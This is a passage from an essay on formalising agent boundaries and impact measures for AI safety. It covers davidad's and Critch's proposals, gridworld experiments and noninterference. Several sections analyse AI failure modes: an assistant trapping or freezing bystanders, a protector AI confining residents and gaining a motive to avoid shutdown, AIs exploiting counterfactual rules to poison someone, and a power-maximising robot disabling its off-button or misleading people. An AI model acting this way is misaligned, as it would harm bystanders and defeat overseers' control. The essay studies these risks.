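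The narrow scope also helps with an objection Stuart Armstrong raised in the discussion of Krakovna's post. He argued that an impact measure has to account for what things mean, because killing a pedestrian is bad while startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure can distinguish the two, since a dead pedestrian removes more options than a pigeon in flight. Turner agreed that an impact measure can get far without accounting for meaning, but not all the way. A vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect what the agent could achieve, so attainable utility would not register it. A boundary rule explicitly protects the pedestrian, wherever he is and however little he matters to the agent's options.

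The AI may treat the patient only because he consented. His consent also makes the ban stricter about undoing the treatment, because he did not agree to have his illness back.

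## Does a ban on boundary violations stop an agent blocking others?

With the starting-state baseline, an agent takes the diner's sushi because her eating it would count as a change to the world. A boundary rule could fail here by giving the agent a motive to interfere, as that baseline does, or by leaving the agent free to interfere when the task supplies a motive. The non-violation rule avoids the first failure almost completely, but not the second.

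### The motive to interfere

Krakovna and colleagues' formal test for an interference incentive, which asks whether meddling pays when there is no task, also works for boundary rules. Under the non-violation rule, the score of a course of action $\pi$ then depends only on the number of violations the agent itself commits, $n_{\text{own}}$:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = -\,n_{\text{own}}(\pi) \le 0.$$

An idle agent normally commits no violations and scores 0, the highest possible score. Its score doesn't change if the diner eats, her neighbour builds a shed or a stranger robs a bank. The exception is an agent that is already driving a car, which improves its score by steering away from a pedestrian, but that would not count as meddling.

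In the sushi world, an agent under this rule therefore behaves like the agent with no penalty, which mostly left the dish alone. But if the route through the dish had been one step shorter than the other route, the agent would have had a reason to knock the sushi off the belt, and only a prohibition could have stopped it.

### Whose food is it?

If the diner's boundary is her skin, the ban allows the agent to take the sushi before she eats it, because the sushi is still outside her boundary. Critch's boundaries also include homes and fenced yards, but a restaurant's conveyor belt is in neither.

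Designers could extend the boundary to property. In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin suggested that this would cover the destruction of somebody's food. A difficulty raised there is that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. The sushi likewise belongs to the restaurant until the diner takes it. A rule that covers property would stop a stranger's robot from knocking the dish to the floor, but only because the food belongs to the restaurant. The restaurant's own robot could remove the dish with the owner's permission, and the diner would still go hungry. An impact penalty with the inaction baseline does not depend on ownership, so it can protect her meal from either robot.

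Property lines also vary from place to place because, as a reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* pointed out, culture, local law and custom set them. The reader saw this as an advantage, because designers could build an AI to match the boundaries that the law already protects. But the AI's rule would then have the same gaps as the law, so if the law lets a landowner fence off the only well, the rule would allow it too.

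### Empty shops and sealed houses

The same question arises with higher stakes in a list of cases that a reader of Lakin's post wrote and davidad answered. Destroying all of somebody's food sources without touching their body would "almost surely not" pierce their boundary, davidad wrote, but completely enclosing their house in concrete while they were inside probably would.

Both acts can starve a person to death, so the difference needs explaining. davidad's test is whether an act makes a simple model of the person less accurate, and that model includes the assumption that people can walk to nearby streets. It predicts that a woman who has run out of milk will go to the shop, and the concrete makes that prediction fail. davidad added that the concrete would cause no further error if she was already effectively imprisoned. He gave no such explanation for the food. Presumably the simple model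 already includes eating, so it can predict that she will search the shops, find nothing and grow weak. Adding a causal arrow from the shops to her stomach would not improve the prediction.

Critch's infiltration formula gives a less certain answer about the concrete. If the woman's position in the town belongs to the environment, the concrete changes only the environment. She perceives the walls and decides what to do about them, so nothing has affected her except through her perceptions. If her position belongs to her actions, the walls override an action and infiltration is positive. The same problem arose with the grasshopper's position, and here it determines whether a ban on infiltration allows an AI to entomb somebody.

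Two of davidad's other verdicts allow things an AI might do to get people out of its way. It may give them things, as long as they have the usual control over whether to accept. It may also offer somebody a bad trade, knowing they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen, provided that nobody has corrupted their tendencies beforehand. An AI that wanted a town's grain could buy it from farmers on terms they would regret. Extending boundaries to property wouldn't prevent this, because the farmers agreed to sell.

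Readers of Lakin's posts suggested other ways to kill people without crossing their boundaries. In the comments on his *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), one suggested emptying the local supermarkets or blocking out the sun. Lakin replied that the first probably violates the farmer's boundary, though not the customer's, and that the second might be a violation. Another suggestion, in the comments on his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), was that an AI could automate the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Lakin answered that breaking a promise of support would be theft, but this answer applies only if the AI made such a promise.

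Because destroying food is not a violation, davidad also wants an AI to have a few constructive goals, such as supplying clean water and food. An AI with these goals has a reason to leave the shops stocked, but it may also have a new reason to interfere with people. If its reward depends on the state of the river, it gains by stopping anyone from opening a factory upstream. That motive is weaker if the reward depends only on how much clean water the AI delivers, although a dirty river would still make the job harder.

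### Blocking one person by helping another

An assistant can block people even when it has no penalty to avoid and gains nothing from their loss. This happens in Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with two simulated people and an AI assistant. The assistant is supposed to help one person, the user. The other person is a bystander who shares the space.

The assistant doesn't know what either of them wants. In the main experiments it tries to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect where they end up:

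$$\mathcal{E}(s) = I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $A$ is an action chosen at random, $S'$ is the person's later position, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two. Someone with five possible moves, each certain to lead to a different square, has $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. Someone boxed in on every side has 0 bits, because every move leaves them where they were.

Bystander disempowerment means that the assistant leaves the bystander with less empowerment than some reference assistant would have. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's average empowerment when the assistant follows the policy $\pi$, the condition is

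$$J_B(\pi_A) < J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the first version of the experiments, the researchers compared the last five rounds of the assistant's training with the first five, when it had learned almost nothing. They counted a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

In the central example, boxes trap the user in a corner, and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant, which can push and pull boxes, learns to push one to the right. This gives the user more room but shuts the bystander in the hallway. The assistant never pulls the box back, and it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

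Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't solve the problem. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another version, the assistant had no body, could move any box and could freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, although its reward had no term for the bystander.

The researchers then moved the goals and a key around to make 110 layouts of the hallway world. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. In a later version of the work, the share ranged from 27% to 96% across procedurally generated worlds. It depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not just on the map.

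These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would block people in ordinary buildings. The program that generates the random maps keeps only maps where boxes can trap the user at the start, and the effect needs a bottleneck that one person can block. The program does throw out maps where the boxes cut the bystander off from the goal before the assistant acts.

The hallway result doesn't depend much on the reference assistant, since an idle one would have left the hallway open, but closer cases do. The researchers also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, which largely protected the bystander but significantly reduced the user's reward. Compared with early training, 55 of the 106 layouts still counted as disempowering. Yet the bystander's empowerment in those layouts was on average only 0.59% lower than with an assistant acting at random, and the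 difference was not statistically significant. A designer who used the random assistant as the reference would probably call the same behaviour harmless.

The non-violation rule would forbid the freeze, because it stops the bystander's decisions from controlling how she moves. The box in the hallway is harder to classify. By davidad's reasoning about the concrete, it is a violation if she can no longer walk to nearby places. If the hallway has another exit, the box is more like a badly parked car, and a rule that forbade every obstruction of that size would stop an assistant from moving furniture. A rule that allowed such obstructions would still let the assistant inconvenience bystanders whenever that was the easiest way to help its user.

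### Minimising everybody's violations

The motive to interfere returns if the AI has to reduce violations by anyone. In a January 2023 comment quoted in Lakin's compilation, davidad named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for AI. Suppose the AI's score is now $W_\pi(s_0) = -\,n_{\text{all}}(\pi)$, where $n_{\text{all}}$ is the number of violations by everybody. An idle AI no longer scores 0, because people still assault each other. Any action that prevents more violations than it causes improves the score, so the AI has an interference incentive by Krakovna and colleagues' definition.

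In a hypothetical town, an AI expects 20 assaults in the coming year. It has identified 40 residents who each have a 30% chance of committing one, which accounts for 12 of the 20. It can confine these residents for the year, and it can also take everyone's knives, which would reduce assaults by 30%. Each assault counts as 1 violation. Confinement is also a violation, and the designers have to decide how much a year of it counts. Taking knives counts as 0 because the designers left property outside the boundary.

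| What the AI does | Assaults | People confined | Total if confinement counts 0.2 | Total if confinement counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Confines the 40 residents | 8 | 40 | 16 | 28 |
| Takes all the knives | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Does both | 5.6 | 40 | 13.6 | 25.6 |

If confinement has a weight of 0.2, the AI does best by locking up all 40 people and taking the knives, although it expects 28 of them would have hurt nobody even with their knives. If the weight is 0.5, it only takes the knives. It gains by confining anyone whose chance of committing an assault is greater than the weight the designers put on confinement. The non-violation rule needs no such weight, because it forbids the AI from confining anyone to improve the total.

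The knife example shows that a protective goal makes gaps in the definition more dangerous. Under the plain rule, an AI exploits a gap only if its task rewards that, whereas an AI that minimises violations always has a reason to look for ways of restricting people that don't count as violations, such as closing the bars or cancelling the night buses. It also has a reason to stay switched on, because if it is doing both things in the table, switching it off would raise the total from 13.6 to 20.

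davidad's own formula for a night-watchman AI, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, doesn't add up violations. It takes the minimum over all citizens,

$$U = \min_i \min(-v_i, -g_i),$$

where $v_i$ is how badly somebody violates citizen $i$'s boundary and $g_i$ is how far that citizen falls short of basic access to natural resources. Only the worst-off citizen counts. This protects minorities, since nobody's murder can be outweighed by small benefits to a crowd. But suppose the AI can prevent the town's last stabbing, which counts 1, only by confining all 1,000 residents at 0.2 each. $U$ rises from −1 to −0.2, so it confines them all. If it can't prevent the stabbing, it can still confine everyone without lowering $U$.

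The formula comes from a tweet, and davidad may not have meant it so literally. In February 2023 he wrote that a night watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, but that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". Defending aggressors' boundaries too would make it harder to justify locking up the 40 residents.

An AI told to keep boundaries intact, whatever threatens them, has even more reason to interfere, because it must also guard against accidents, diseases and people's own choices. Raw fish, for example, occasionally carries worms that burrow into the stomach wall. If the diner's food lies outside her boundary, the AI would take her sushi, just as the agent with the starting-state baseline does, because taking it violates no boundary and makes a future breach slightly less likely.

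### The case for a protector

The plain rule only requires an AI to avoid committing violations itself. Criminals and other AIs violate boundaries too, and the AI may stand by while one of them releases a virus.

Anthropic accepts a drawback of this kind for its model Claude. The hard constraints in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) limit Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist in a bioweapons attack, but the constraints don't require it always to prevent one. Anthropic acknowledges that this has unattractive results. For instance, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. In return, Anthropic expects more predictable behaviour, and Claude can always satisfy every constraint by refusing to act. An AI that had to minimise violations could not rely on refusal, because violations by others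 would continue.

When a reader of Lakin's compilation argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical, Lakin wondered whether the theory needed something like "minimize net boundary violations" after all. He disliked how close this came to utilitarianism and left the question open.

Eric Neyman makes a fuller argument for a protector in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). ASI is artificial superintelligence, and Neyman expects its arrival to be dangerous even if developers know how to align it. If many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could carry out bioterrorism. If only a few do, a country falling behind might start a war before its rival gains a decisive advantage. He therefore proposes that the leading powers agree to build one superhuman AI to keep the peace.

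The job is narrower than minimising all violations. Neyman leaves individual murders to ordinary police and has the AI deal with invasions, genocide and engineered viruses. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would first warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and then, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. But the AI would also have to watch the world closely enough to detect such plots, prevent others from building a comparable AI that might defy it, and resist shutdown except through procedures agreed in advance. The AI in the made-up town had reason to take the same kinds of action. Neyman wants people to authorise such actions openly, with a process for amending the AI's duties or retiring it.

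One of Neyman's readers thought that a global monopoly on force came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and preferred faster work on defensive technology. Another asked how the AI would define the start of violence, whether trespassing would count, and whether anyone could step in if a state massacred a regional minority that then tried to secede. A third pointed out that countries now bargain with war as a last resort, so an AI that banned war would change each country's options if talks failed. Neyman expects the powers to settle some of these matters by compromise, and concedes that they might have to make an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China's agreement.

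### Strengthening people's own defences

An AI can also reduce violations by making people harder to harm. Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* gives the example of somebody stabbing a cat with a sword. This requires a sword to exist, the sword to reach the cat, and the cat to fail to dodge or resist it. Protectors can therefore restrict weapons, keep threats away from potential victims, or strengthen the victims' defences. Lakin's examples of the first two include predictive policing and, in some fictional societies, eliminating likely psychopaths. His examples of the third include vaccines, encryption and an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages.

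He prefers the last approach. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares protection from outside to keeping a child indoors all day, when a parent could instead help the child grow stronger. In the made-up town, the AI could offer people better locks or an escort home without having to confine anybody. This works only if residents can refuse the help. An AI whose score rose with the strength of people's defences would gain by vaccinating them against their will.

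A reader doubted that defences would stay defensive, because people have used almost every weapon to strike inside somebody else's boundary. Lakin shared the worry. He replied that encryption is an exception, because being able to encrypt a message doesn't help anyone break into another person's computer, but he wasn't sure that any physical defence was equally safe. The reader added that the physical defence easiest to verify is a solid shell around whatever needs protecting, though only up to a certain force of impact. Such a shell would also confine anyone inside, much as the concrete does.

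Personal defences may also be too weak for the threats that worry Neyman. One of his readers argued that if anybody can cheaply build a weapon that copies itself, such as an engineered virus, governments have to find it before someone uses it. The reader suggested using AI inspectors that search only for such weapons and have their memories wiped after each report. Another reader replied that people would have good reason to distrust a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that governments would be tempted to use the inspectors for other purposes once they existed.

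Designers could give an AI a protective goal and also forbid it to violate boundaries itself. In the made-up town, it could then offer locks and escorts but could not confine the 40 residents, whatever weight confinement had in the total. It could still take everybody's knives, because property lies outside the boundary there. If the designers put property inside the boundary, the AI could take knives only from owners who agreed.

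## Does measuring a violation require a baseline?

Critch's infiltration formula doesn't use a starting state or a do-nothing history as a baseline. But somebody has to choose a probability distribution over histories of the world before the formula gives a number, and that number doesn't show how much of the leak the AI caused. Most ways of choosing the distribution or working out the AI's share of the leak reintroduce a baseline by comparing the actual world with some other one.

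### An attack that was certain to happen

In the earlier example of a one-bit interior, suppose the environment overwrites the bit at every step. If a fair coin sets the new bit, infiltration is 1 bit per step. If the coin is biased and the new bit is 1 with probability $q$, infiltration is $h(q)$, the binary entropy of the coin. This falls to 0.081 bits when $q$ is 0.99, to 0.011 bits when $q$ is 0.999, and to zero when the new bit is always 1.

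The environment completely controls the interior in all of these cases. But the formula measures only what an observer would learn by looking at the environment's bit, which is nothing if the observer already knows the bit will be 1.

An attack that was certain to happen therefore adds nothing to measured infiltration. Suppose an AI's program makes it release a sedative gas into a building at noon whatever else happens, and the distribution reflects this. Observing the environment just before noon doesn't improve the prediction that the people inside will lose consciousness, so the sedation doesn't count as infiltration. If the AI had instead tossed a coin to decide whether to release the gas, the release could have added up to 1 bit. A safety rule based on infiltration alone would favour an AI that was certain to attack over one that might not.

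Critch's description error can detect the gas. If a decision rule gives a person a 5% chance of losing consciousness at the next step and the gas makes it certain, the rule's error is $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits. But a rule fitted to histories that include the gas predicts the collapse perfectly, so its error is zero. The rule therefore has to serve as a reference for how the person behaves when nobody is attacking them.

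### Choosing the histories

Dalcy, who has written online about formalising boundaries, reached a similar objection by thinking about Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. Some Lenia patterns glide across the screen and hold together when other things hit them. Dalcy thinks such a glider seems to have a boundary because we imagine it mostly surviving bullets and other hazards.

Calculating the glider's infiltration requires choosing which histories of the Lenia world are possible and how likely each one is. One choice is a world that contains only the glider, moving in a random direction from a random starting point. So little happens there that many arbitrary divisions of the world into an inside and an outside would probably leak very little too, which Dalcy calls "accidental boundary-ness". Adding histories with bullets and other patterns should rule out the accidental boundaries,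 but somebody then has to decide which hazards to include. Histories whose starting conditions make everything dissolve into noise presumably deserve little weight, a judgement Dalcy found quite subjective.

The physical world may have one correct distribution that all observers could agree on. Without one, Dalcy would start from the stable mechanisms in a world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. A history in which the glider dodges a bullet counts because such a gun could produce it. The next step is to write these mechanisms as a causal model and test the boundary by intervening on the model.

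*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that loose definitions of Markov blankets obscure the difference between learning by observing and learning by intervening. An agent needs a causal model of the world and of its own boundary to work out the effects of its actions, and from this the commentary concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". Computer security has a similar dispute. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, distinguishes the sharing of information from its flow, and finds that the causal factors in a theory of flow are very hard to treat properly.

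### Interventions in place of observations

Dalcy's model for such tests was a method that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, developed for finding agents in causal experiments. To test whether a variable $W$ directly affects a variable $V$, the experimenter sets every other variable to fixed values $y$ and then changes only $W$. There is a causal arrow from $W$ to $V$ if, for some $y$ and some pair of settings $w$ and $w'$,

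$$P\big(V \mid do(Y=y, W=w)\big) \neq P\big(V \mid do(Y=y, W=w')\big).$$

Here $do$ means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. This test detects the environment's control over the one-bit interior even if the environment's bit has always been 1, because the interior changes when the experimenter sets that bit to 0.

Kenton and colleagues identify agents by changing the consequences of their actions. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of reaching it. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has learned this, the mouse goes left. It counts as an agent because it would adapt in this way.

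A similar test can detect influence that passes through a person's perceptions, which infiltration does not capture. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had called this design safe because the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the designers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the model and therefore the system's recommendations. The system is then adapting to how it alters opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on people. The test does not require specifying what the user's opinion would have been without that influence.

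These tests require a lot of control. The experimenter needs a defined procedure for setting each variable, and Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that interventions can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. That is feasible in a simulation, but nobody can do it to a human brain. The experimenter also has to decide in advance what belongs to the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody turns its heater into a cooler. By this definition, it isn't an agent by itself, but the thermostat and its designers together are an agent.

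Interventions probably do not remove the need for a baseline. An arrow from the environment into the body exists if any two settings of the environment give different results, so every human body has one, because a knife could go in. The arrow shows that the environment can get past the boundary, whether or not anything has. To measure the strength of the influence, the experimenter has to give each setting a weight. Equal weights for 0 and 1 give 1 bit, as with the fair coin, and weights of 99% and 1% give 0.081 bits, as before. To call the gas at noon a violation, the experimenter has to compare it with one specific alternative, presumably clean air. A set of interventions is therefore like a list of possible baselines, and judging an actual event means choosing one of them.

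### The AI's share of the blame

Infiltration also adds up influence from every source, whereas under davidad's definition the AI is responsible only for the prediction errors that its action "counterfactually" causes. The definition doesn't specify what the AI does in the counterfactual world. He judges that omitting a beneficial action pierces no boundary, which suggests he means a world where the AI does nothing.

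Whether an act is a violation can depend on which version of doing nothing it is compared with. Suppose a robot replaced the night nurse in a care home and has given one resident her insulin every evening since. One night it also gives her a sedative she has refused. If it had done nothing at that moment, she would have stayed awake, so the sedative is a violation. If it had stood idle since it arrived, nobody would have given her the insulin and she might already be dead. Compared with that history, the sedative has hardly harmed her. If the owners had never bought the robot, the nurse would still be there to give the insulin, so the sedative is again a violation.

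Even a well-chosen inaction baseline fails when two attackers act together. Suppose two AIs each put a lethal dose of poison in a man's tea, and he drinks it and dies. If either of them had done nothing, the other's dose would still have killed him. Let $D(a,b)$ be 1 if he dies and 0 if he lives, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 for an AI that adds poison and 0 for one that doesn't. The effects of the two AIs are

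$$D(1,1)-D(0,1)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad D(1,1)-D(1,0)=0.$$

Two copies of an AI could kill him while both obey the rule, because neither causes an additional death. A single AI could also kill him without breaking the rule if it expected somebody else to poison him anyway.

More physical detail helps in this case. The first AI's molecules wouldn't be in the man's body if that AI had done nothing, so a measure that tracks every molecule registers both doses. A simple model like davidad's, which leaves molecules out, may miss the doses. Detail doesn't help if each AI presses a button and either button opens the same gas valve, because the gas is then the same whether one AI presses or both do.

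Designers could also divide the blame using the Shapley value, which Critch suggested for sorting boundary features. It averages an AI's effect over every order in which the participants might have joined. Whichever poisoner joins first raises the number of deaths from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the blame. The table also includes a guest who only watched.

| What the designers compare | First AI | Second AI | Guest |
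|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world with one where this participant did nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The actual world with the starting state, when the man was alive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every order of joining in (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Only the Shapley value separates the poisoners from the guest. It still requires an inaction baseline for the whole group, because its calculation starts from a world in which none of them acts. It also assigns each of a thousand poisoners only 0.001 of a death. A penalty based on these shares would hardly deter any of them, so a ban would have to treat every share above zero as a violation.

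### Comparing every possible history

Computer security has a concept that detects both poisoners and needs no probabilities. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted to define what it means for one group of users to have no effect on what another group sees. They treat a computer as a machine that receives a sequence $w$ of commands from its users. Let $\mathrm{purge}_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from group $G$ deleted, and let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after the sequence. Group $G$ is noninterfering with group $G'$ if

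$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u\big(\mathrm{purge}_G(w)\big)$$

for every possible sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$.

In a boundary version of this rule, $G$ would be the AI and the output would be the state of a person's interior. The purged sequence, in which the AI does nothing, is an inaction baseline. But designers no longer have to predict which history will happen, because the rule covers all of them. The two-button case violates the rule because in one possible sequence only the first AI presses, and deleting that press keeps the valve shut. So does the case of the gas at noon, however certain the gas was. The AI also can't comply by curing a patient and then restoring his illness, because the rule covers sequences that stop while he is well.

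But the plain rule forbids all influence, even a cure or a remark. Goguen and Meseguer allow exceptions for channels, which are sets of commands that one group may use to affect another. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studied the case where influence may pass only through an intermediary. In his example, messages travel from the "red" side of an encryption device to the "black" side. Message bodies must pass through the encryption unit, and addresses through a bypass. A red action may affect the black side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between.

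Critch's boundary has the same structure, with perception as the intermediary between the environment and the interior. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. So a noninterference rule that allows influence through a person's eyes and ears doesn't rule out swindling, and neither does the infiltration formula.

Goguen and Meseguer's rules can also depend on permission. A user may be unable to affect anyone with a certain command until someone with the authority to grant its use does so, and another command revokes that permission. This models fairly well how someone lets an electrician into a house for a repair and then asks them to leave.

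Rushby's method for proving noninterference checks one action at a time. One condition is that if the policy forbids an action from affecting user $u$, the machine must look the same to $u$ before and after the action. The baseline is therefore the current state, as in Nayebi's design. In Rushby's machine nothing changes between actions, so the state before an action is also the state that would have followed from doing nothing. A person's body keeps changing by itself, so comparing it with its state before an action can give a different result from comparing it with what would have happened without the action.

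A larger difficulty is that noninterference is all or nothing. A programmer can prevent one user's commands from having any effect on another user's screen, but a robot that moves its arm also moves the air that people nearby breathe. Designers would have to allow small effects, and would then need a way to measure their size and probably weights for the different histories. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found that even formally verified computer systems use different specifications of noninterference, often with small variations that complicate what the proofs guarantee.

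### Lists of forbidden acts

Checking an action against a fixed list of rules requires no comparison with another history. Operating systems, for example, check each request to read or change a file against a table of which users may do so. An AI's list could forbid it to put certain chemicals in anyone's drink or to enter a home without the owner's permission. Each poisoner would break the first rule, whatever the other did.

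But the list has to describe the acts themselves. If it forbids "harming" people, somebody has to decide what they would have been like unharmed. A list of banned chemicals avoids that question but doesn't cover a poison nobody had thought of.

Rushby considers access rules a poor definition of security for a similar reason. He writes that it is easy to build systems that satisfy the letter of such rules and are obviously insecure. For example, a program with no right to send a secret file could signal the file's contents by filling and emptying a shared disk. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* argues more generally that designers can't capture security properties just by outlawing certain behaviours. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a discussion of davidad's proposal, includes the objection that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival,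 and that following one could even lead to a dystopia. This objection seems too strong for a list that only supplements other safeguards, but a capable AI constrained by the list alone would probably find something it leaves out.

### Maximising people's power

An AI could instead try to keep people as capable as possible of getting whatever they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out such an objective. The robot doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide set of possible goals and estimates $C_h^g(s)$, the discounted probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$. With the parameter value they recommend, the person's power in bits is

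$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^2.$$

Someone who can choose among eight certain outcomes has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses whose four possible outcomes are all different counts as 0.

The robot then favours actions that lead to more power for people over the long run. It needs no reference state, because it only has to rank the actions open to it. It has no reason to make a cured patient ill again, since illness would reduce what he can do.

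Dropping the baseline in this way also drops consent. If forced surgery would make somebody more capable, the objective favours it. The robot would also take power from one person to give it to others, although the formula limits such trades. The combined power of everyone at one moment is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose $\xi$ is 1 and three people have 1 bit each. The robot can raise two of them to 3 bits by taking away the third person's only choice. The sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so $P$ rises from about −0.58 to −0.32 and the robot prefers the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit is safe from any gain to $k$ others who also start with 1 bit if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. To protect it against a thousand such people, $\xi$ would have to be about 10.

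Their analysis predicts other unwelcome behaviour. Under most parameter settings, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless people are too likely to use the buttons or depend too much on the robot. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would make their goals harder to reach.

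The results also depend heavily on the robot's model of people. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. This assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, gives the robot a reason to make commitments, because each one raises people's estimated power.

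Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use human power as a limit on another task, for example by requiring that long-term human power never fall below its initial level. They warn that this requirement might be impossible to satisfy. The requirement would also bring back the starting-state baseline. If a couple wanted to spend their savings on a wedding, which would leave them with fewer options, the robot would have to make up the difference or stop them.

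## What counts as the undisturbed state of a protected agent?

To call an act a violation, an observer usually has to compare the person affected with an undisturbed version of them. That undisturbed state can be defined in at least six ways. Three resemble the baselines of impact measures: the person's state when the designers switched the AI on, their state if the AI had never existed, and their state if the AI does nothing from now on. The other three are how such people typically function, what the person is entitled to, and what the person's own decisions would bring about. Philosophers who study coercion and harm have needed such a comparison since the 1960s and still disagree about which one to use.

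### Six candidates and four cases

Four hypothetical cases show how the candidate definitions differ. A woman gives up meat and leaves her church for her own reasons. A dictator's police locked another woman in her house before the AI existed, and the AI now pours concrete around the house. A town lets the AI run its farms for thirty years, until nobody else knows how to farm, and then the AI stops. A man is dying of a disease the AI didn't cause, and the AI withholds a cure.

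The table shows whether each person ends up away from the undisturbed state. Who moved them there is a separate question.

| Undisturbed state | Woman who changes her mind | Prisoner behind concrete | Town without its farms | Dying man without the cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When designers switched the AI on | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Had the AI never existed | No | Only if someone would have freed her | Yes | No |
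| If the AI does nothing from now on | No | Only if someone would have freed her | No | No |
| Typical functioning | Only if the change is unusual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What they are entitled to | No | Yes | Only if the AI owed them food | Only if the AI owed him the cure |
| What their own decisions would bring about | No | Depends on which obstacles count | Depends on which obstacles count | Depends on which obstacles count |

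Most people would presumably want the answer to be no for the woman who leaves her church, and yes for the prisoner and the town. They would probably disagree about the dying man. davidad's answer for him is no, because he doesn't count failing to take a beneficial action as an impact.

Using a person's starting state as the baseline gives the strangest results. An AI that had to keep people as it found them would have a reason to talk a woman who had since left her church into going back. A child who was five when the designers switched the AI on would move further from the undisturbed state every year. Groups raise the same problem. The discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* included a suggestion that a friendship or a company also has a boundary worth protecting, but such boundaries sometimes dissolve without any member seeing that as a failure.

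If davidad is right about the cure, comparison with a world that never had the AI works well for everyone except the prisoner. But that world gets harder to describe with every year the AI runs. For example, a child whose parents met through an AI matchmaker wouldn't exist in that world, so she has no undisturbed state there.

davidad's verdict that more concrete adds no prediction error for someone already imprisoned is right only if the woman would have stayed locked in. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the regime falls and a new government opens the doors. Over ten years, her chance of release is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and the concrete takes it away. If the regime is secure, though, the AI can serve as her second jailer indefinitely without violating anything.

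A baseline in which the AI does nothing from now on doesn't protect the town, because an AI that stops running the farms matches that baseline. Each earlier step was harmless too. The AI offered to do the farming, the residents accepted, and they forgot a skill they no longer needed.

Typical functioning gives the expected answers for both the prisoner and the town, but it fits unusual people badly. If an AI secretly altered a deaf man so that he could hear, he would function more typically, so the alteration wouldn't count as a disturbance under this standard. What is typical can also change. Once an AI has made most people in a country dependent on its company, it is unusual not to be dependent.

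The candidate closest to Critch's definition of a violation is the state that the person's own decisions would bring about. The case of the woman who left her church poses no problem for this candidate. But the prisoner's decision to go out would take effect only if there were no lock, and the dying man's decision to take the cure only if the AI handed it over. Anyone who imagines the prisoner without the lock but the dying man still without the cure has already assumed that the lock is a disturbance and the AI's refusal isn't.

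A person's way of deciding also changes. If designers fit Critch's decision rule to the woman only once, when they switch the AI on, the rule no longer describes her after she leaves her church, and the starting-state problem returns. If they refit the rule every week, an AI that shifts her outlook slightly each week never causes a noticeable misfit.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch argues that it is mostly useful for people to influence one another's preferences, because people who want the same things cooperate more easily. But he wants to know when such a change in preferences is good. People can use Bayes' theorem to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, but there is no comparable rule for revising preferences. Critch asks where such rules could come from, other than our preferences about the rules themselves.

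### Threats, offers and the slave case

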